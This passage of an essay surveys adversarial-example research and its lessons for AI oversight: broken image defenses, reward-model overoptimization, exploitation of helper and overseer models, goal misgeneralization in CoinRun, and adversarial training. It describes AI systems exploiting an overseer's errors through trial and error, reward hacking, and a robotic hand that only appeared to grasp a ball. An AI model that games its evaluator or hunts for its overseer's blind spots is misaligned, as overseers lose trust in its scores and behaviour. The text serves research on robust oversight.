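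Accuracy that stays above zero when the attacker may change anything is another sign of gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on machine learning in voting, reports that one attack left a network with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which allows the attacker to replace the whole picture. The accuracy should have been zero, and the researchers attributed the result to gradient masking.

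Gradient masking doesn't require rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes surprisingly strong masking in networks where every step has an ordinary gradient. A developer may therefore mask the gradient without intending to or noticing.

### Defenses that had passed adaptive attacks

The obvious remedy was for developers to test their own defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Almost none did in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech. They got around all thirteen, mostly with well-known techniques.

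The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. The budget is about 8/255, except for the second row, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Reported accuracy under attack | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Many networks combined by an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from one another | 48% | 0% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer | 13% | 0% |
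| The same, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% |
| Deleting random pixels and reconstructing the picture | 35% | 15% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Blending the picture with other pictures | 57% | 44% |
| A set of adversarially trained detectors | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the second defense with PGD, the method its developers had used, but with different settings. The developers had run it for only ten steps. Making each step three times as large lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Making three attempts per picture lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to a method that starts from a picture the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it lowered accuracy to 0%.

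The networks were the same throughout, so each figure before the last was only an upper bound on their robust accuracy. If δ_A is the perturbation that an attack A settles on, then

Pr[ f(x + δ) = y for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ] ≤ Pr[ f(x + δ_A) = y ].

A network's accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, the share of pictures it classifies correctly under every allowed attack. The gap may be large even after several attacks. If one attack fools the network on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack, but the true figure is zero. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting a picture as safe only if it survives every attack tried. A mathematical proof of robustness gives a lower bound, which no later attack can overturn.

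Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the results don't measure how often defenses fail in general. But they reported on every defense they had initially selected, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results. Some defenses kept some accuracy under attack. Those that kept the most included adversarial training, which seems to have supplied most of it. For example, the network behind the picture-blending defense had an accuracy of 42.5% without any blending, so the blending added little or nothing.

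### A contest with no perturbation budget

All of these tests limited how far the attacker could change a picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Christiano, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without that limit. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, and an attacker could submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously agreed was clearly one or the other.

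The rules let a model answer "bird" or "bicycle" or decline to answer, and declining never counted as a mistake. To stop models from always declining, the rules required them to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers received the model's code and parameters, and a single confident mistake was enough to break the defense. Half of the prize money would go to the first defense that survived for 90 days.

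Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, and the main contest would begin only after someone had convincingly defended against them. They expected many entries to do well in the warm-up by fitting those particular attacks. There seems to be no published account of a defense winning the main prize, so the contest is more useful as a design than as evidence of how robust models are. The design has no perturbation budget, but people must judge every successful attack, and it works only for questions on which they agree.

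### A defense from 2024

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported a defense that seemed to succeed where the others had failed, and presented it as a step towards making machines see as people do. A person sees an object as a stream of slightly different images, because the eyes are always moving and see less detail away from the center of view. The defense imitates this by giving the network several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and color changes.

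The defense also combines predictions from the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still mostly indicate a dog. Their rule for combining the predictions, CrossMax, is based on auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each class instead of the average. An attacker therefore gains little by completely fooling one layer.

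"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. Some adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Attacks on the network with no limit on the size of the perturbation produced pictures that looked like the target class to people. The paper hypothesized that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

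In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its published code and attacked it at the same budget of 8/255. They first tested the original attack on a network modified so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the published claims.

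The main obstacle to the attack was CrossMax, which masked the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, made adversarial examples for this easier network, and used them against the original. They also averaged the gradient over the defense's randomness. The table shows the drop in accuracy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
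| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from 100 test pictures, so they are approximate. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the larger and adversarially trained versions because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. The 78% figure has therefore not been directly refuted, but it comes from the same AutoAttack test that was wrong by about 50 points for the released version.

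The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected it and now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

The case also weakens an optimistic argument. Davis had been encouraged by robust networks whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people. But this defense and the pixel-deleting defense that Tramèr and colleagues studied both had that property with very little robustness. Meaningful gradients are therefore not good evidence that a network is robust, even though robust networks often have them.

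### Lessons for testing safety measures

Evaluations of language model defenses in 2025 and 2026 have found much the same pattern, so the lessons researchers usually draw from it probably apply beyond images. They conclude that whoever tests a safety measure should know how it works and try to defeat it, that its developers should publish their threat model (what they assume an attacker knows and can change), and that nobody should rely on a fixed set of tests.

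Adversarial training shows that not every defense fails. Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry's group and could not push its accuracy below the modest figure the group had claimed, and AutoAttack later lowered that figure by less than two points. Mądry's group had checked for the usual signs of gradient masking. The history of broken defenses is good evidence that small perturbations have no easy fix. It is weaker evidence that no fix exists, because each break shows only that one defense and its developers' test were inadequate.

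A fixed test can rank defenses of a familiar kind, but it is least reliable for a new idea, which may happen to block the particular attacks in the test. AutoAttack, for example, measured the robustness of the adversarially trained network quite accurately but gave a badly wrong result for the defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They found that AutoAttack only partly broke two defenses that their own attacks broke completely.

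Adaptive testing, however, can't be automated. An expert has to spend time on each defense, and the result depends on how skilled and persistent the expert is. Repaired Go programs also held up against the attacks their developers had trained them on, but failed when researchers trained new adversaries.

Readers can check a defense's claim more easily when its threat model is published. One of the thirteen defenses claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST digits after an attacker had changed 55 pixels, although changing 25 is enough to make people see a different digit. Anyone who knew the 55-pixel limit could tell that the claim was implausible before running an attack. But a precise threat model can still be the wrong one. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

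The advice to assume a perfectly informed attacker is the most debatable of the three. Real attackers often know less, and a measure that fails against an ideal attacker may still stop most others. Secrecy sometimes helps. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks that rely on transfer typically succeed less than half the time, and Carlini and Wagner had to make much larger changes to defeat the random detector. But secrecy barely helped the eleven-class detector, which an attacker could defeat by practicing on a copy.

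An AI system that learns to exploit its overseer may also have no access to the overseer's parameters and see only the scores it receives. It may still be able to find the overseer's errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only a model's outputs can match or beat gradient attacks when the gradients are masked. A developer who tests an overseer with masked gradients using gradient attacks alone could therefore find no errors, even though trial and error would reach some.

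## Whether a classifier's errors predict failure under optimization

An overseer's errors do harm only if a system finds them. How often that happens depends on how hard the system searches and how highly the errors score. Adversarial examples show that learned models have errors close to ordinary inputs, but they don't show how hard a system will search for such errors or how highly they will score.

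### How selection magnifies a rare error

Consider again the learned judge that gives one bad plan in a million a higher score than any good one. A planner that draws n plans at random and carries out the highest-scoring one will choose a bad plan with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

This is 0.01% for the best of 100 plans and 63% for the best of a million.

The calculation assumes that the planner draws each plan independently from the source that the one-in-a-million figure describes, and that nobody corrects the judge or checks the winning plan. Its most important assumption is that bad plans outscore all the good ones. That assumption would fail if, for example, a bad plan outscored 99.9% of good plans but lost to the best 0.1%.

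| Plans drawn | Chance of a bad plan if it outscores every good one | Chance if it outscores 99.9% of good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 1% | under 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | practically zero |

In the last column, searching harder eventually removes the danger, because a large sample nearly always contains a good plan that scores higher than the bad one. The argument therefore works only if some bad plans score at the very top of the scale. Adversarial examples are some evidence that such errors exist, since a model can be more confident about an altered picture than about any ordinary one, as when a model classified the tortoise as a tank with 99.999% confidence.

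The risk also depends on how the planner uses the scores. If it picks at random from the top 1% of its plans, the chance of a bad one is at most 0.01%, however many plans it draws. But it will usually pass over the best plan.

A gradient search can find errors that are too rare to turn up in a random sample. In the linear cat-or-dog classifier described earlier, an attacker who chose the direction of each pixel's change at random would change the label from "cat" to "dog" less than once in 10¹⁷⁰ attempts, while one who followed the gradient would do it in one step. However, this requires inputs that can change smoothly, and the attacker must either know the classifier's parameters or estimate the gradient from its outputs.

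Reinforcement learning falls between the two. It uses only the scores, but it makes high-scoring outputs more likely and then samples again from the changed model. After many rounds, the model can produce outputs that the original would almost never have produced.

### What happens to true quality

Developers often optimize a language model's answers to score well on a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects the quality of the answers. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they treated the scores of one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth and called this the "gold" score.

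The researchers used the gold model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. In the main experiments, they trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the answers away from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence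 and the original model's gold score is zero, the gold score after optimization is

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes how fast true quality rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization undoes the gain. With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, true quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. With best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, two invented values, quality peaks at 1.25 with the best of about 1,400 answers and returns to zero with the best of about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

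Gao and his coauthors chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested whether it predicted results they had not yet seen, for up to 60,000 answers.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. As they grew, β fell smoothly, so true quality peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making the language model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

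Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow a bell curve. An answer that scores s points above average is then better than average by

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, only half of the apparent improvement is real, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

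Such a failure looks more like a visible shortcut than like the invisible noise added to the panda image. The results support the claim that optimization exploits errors in a learned score, but they don't show that these errors have the same cause as image classifiers' errors. The gold score is also a substitute for human judgment. It came from the same family of models as the proxy scores, so it may share errors with them that the experiment couldn't detect.

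Later work found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts on the answers instead of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these verdicts well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Penalizing length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

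*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with a much larger gold model, of 70 billion parameters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With M training comparisons and a KL divergence of up to K, performance grew roughly as

√min(log M, K).

So beyond a certain point, more optimization achieves nothing without more data, and the data needed grows exponentially with the amount of optimization. If the unknown constants in this law were 1, 90,000 comparisons would support a divergence of about 11, and doubling that divergence would take 8 billion comparisons.

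### Whether there has to be an attacker

In these experiments, true quality fell once best-of-n selection was strong enough, even though best-of-n has no goals and only compares numbers, and nobody was trying to fool the proxy. This weakens the objection that, because an image classifier has no goals and its attacker is outside the system, we can learn little from its errors about AI systems that nobody is attacking.

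The objection holds for a classifier that works alone. Holiday photographs, for example, aren't selected to mislead the program that sorts them. But whether a classifier's errors matter depends on what developers connect it to. Most proposals for aligning an advanced AI system rely on helper models to train or check it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean used their own judgment, not measurements, to rate how able the main system would be to exploit its helper under each proposal and how much incentive it would have to do so.

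| How developers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| To help people oversee the system, as in debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| As a source of behavior to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| As a model that consults copies of itself, which the main system then imitates | High | Low | Medium |
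| As an auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A system that imitates has little to gain from its helper's errors, but its abilities also stop at about the human level. An auditing tool seems safe because it gives the system no training signal, but if developers abandon or adjust a training run whenever the tool raises an alarm, they are still selecting to some extent for systems that don't set it off.

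Gleave and McLean worried less about errors in the main system, since a well-aligned system that others can sometimes fool is not necessarily dangerous. In March 2023, they estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of a solution after that, and a 35% chance of none at all. By "solve" they meant only that nobody could exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, so the estimates are fairly pessimistic. They preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when some of the models involved are vulnerable.

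### Generating and maximizing

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, was more hopeful about what networks learn. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because a future designed without one part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, might be worthless. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet networks that learn from photographs do not generate faces without noses, and almost all the generated faces she had seen looked normal.

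She thinks leaving out a whole component of human values is a mistake people make when they write those values down from memory. A network that learns from examples makes smaller errors, which shrink further with more data. Small errors might also be acceptable, because people's values already differ. An AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse for most of us than a future shaped by another person's values.

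In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis discusses Grace's example and agrees that leaving something out now seems less likely. He objects that a function can be right about nearly every natural input and still be unsafe to use for "an enormous search for unnatural (highly optimized) inputs". Other critics made the same point about faces. A generator produces typical faces, but a search for the image that a network scores as most face-like would probably produce something nobody would call a face. Grace's defenders answered that people don't use face generators this way, and that even a generator's most probable output is an ordinary face.

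Both sides are right about the kind of system they describe. Salvatore and colleagues found that most of the images an optimizer produced to satisfy a classifier looked like noise, whereas image generators make pictures good enough to train other networks. If future systems produce plans by imitating good ones, Grace's comparison to image generators fits. If they search for the plan with the highest score, the classifier is the better comparison. The experiments on reward models cover the range between these cases. At d = 0 the model generates answers without any optimization. Moderate optimization improves the answers, and too much makes them worse.

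Developers therefore have reason to optimize somewhat, but also to stop. Grace expects users to prefer systems that do a job predictably to systems that maximize a goal in unforeseen ways, because few users can specify their goals well enough. She adds that the market may still push optimization further than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on other people.

### Agents that do not try to fool their evaluator

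Other alignment researchers blame one design, in which an agent aims to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could bring him up to care about hard work, or to care about whatever she would rate as hard work. At first, he would behave much the same either way. But as he grew cleverer, he would look for flaws in her judgment if he cared about her ratings, whereas caring about hard work would give him no reason to.

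The boy who cares about work can still make mistakes. After reading some popular neuroscience, he might overrate the idea of having a friend operate on his brain to cure his distraction. But he isn't looking for plans he overrates, and if he is sensible he will try to avoid them. An agent that considers a few plans and picks one it likes is in a similar position. Only an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest rating is bound to run into its evaluator's worst errors.

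Critics reply that somebody still has to give the boy the right value. If his mother praises him whenever he takes on something difficult, he may come to value difficulty itself and enroll in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. An AI that was supposed to value diamonds might come to value pictures of diamonds if its trainers once rewarded a picture by mistake. The defenders answer that slightly wrong values can be harmless enough to avoid disaster, whereas a single overrated plan is enough to ruin an unlimited search.

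This argument weakens the claim that every advanced agent will attack its own evaluator, but it gives less reason to think that training is safe from the evaluator's errors. In the reward-model experiments, reinforcement learning strengthened whatever behavior the proxy scored highly, including behavior it scored highly by mistake. This didn't require the language models to aim for a high score. An agent that never looks for flaws in its evaluator could therefore still have learned habits that exploit them.

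### The agent that ran past the coin

Showing that a system pursues the wrong goal takes more evidence than showing that it makes errors. The best-known example of a system pursuing the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still getting past enemies and obstacles competently.

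They call this goal misgeneralization. An agent shows it if it gets little reward in new conditions but still acts capably, as if it were pursuing some other reward. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's moves τ, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it merely follows a fixed policy. The first must make the observed moves more probable:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

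A network that labels a panda "gibbon" can't be tested this way, because it takes no series of actions that a goal could explain and has no separate skill that remains intact despite the error. Langosco and colleagues cite the debate over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features to show how hard it is to distinguish a failure of ability from a failure of aim in a classifier.

Even in CoinRun, the distinction depends on behavior alone. An agent that could recognize a coin only at the end of a level might act like one whose goal was only to go right. The researchers tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end, and the results favored "go right". Coin counts can also mislead, because an agent often hits a coin by accident. In a retest, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the standard agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps only because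 it avoided monsters and lava.

The same group found other unintended goals. In one maze game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. They trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful they collected them all before opening the remaining chests. Other agents had learned to reach a yellow line, and nothing in their training indicated whether color or shape mattered. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time.

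These results are better evidence of unintended goals than anything from image classifiers, but they involve no search for errors. The researchers moved a coin, which is a distribution shift. The reward was also correct throughout, unlike in specification gaming, so the agents had no flawed score to exploit.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. But the trainer has to know to vary the coin's position. This is obvious in a game with one coin, but when an agent has a complicated job, the trainer may find out what to vary only after the agent fails.

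### Why adversarial training is hard to apply to plans

Adversarial training on photographs can use a perturbation budget because the correct label stays the same after every allowed change. Plans have no such budget, since changing "test the vaccine before distributing it" to "test the vaccine after distributing it" alters one word and makes a good plan dangerous, while a complete rewrite might leave the plan just as good. If trainers allow only tiny changes, most of the judge's errors will remain uncorrected, but larger changes will often make the old labels wrong.

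Researchers could drop the budget and ask people to label whatever the search finds. Daniel Ziegler describes such an experiment in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP. His team wanted a text generator that never introduced an injury, which stood in for catastrophic behavior by a future AI. They trained a classifier adversarially to detect injuries and drew new samples from the generator until the classifier accepted one. Gleave and McLean cite the team's finding that such systems remained exploitable after a lot of adversarial training. People can easily tell whether a passage describes an injury, but plans are much harder to judge.

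Christiano's answer in 2018 was to keep training on the inputs that the system itself generates. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reward models. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy on fresh judgments before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final score is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

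Retraining therefore adds βd log k. The gain slows down, since going from 10 stages to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. Retraining also does not reduce the part of the error that α already reflects, such as random noise in the proxy. The researchers derived this from their formula and did not test it.

Retraining also works better when each repair takes fewer labels. Optimists expect larger models to need fewer, and Howe and colleagues found some evidence of this in adversarial training. KataGo is less encouraging, since it had to learn to resist ring attacks more or less one at a time. Gleave and McLean also warn that a system might find new errors faster than people can correct them, or learn to deceive people instead. Something like this deception has already happened by accident, when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.
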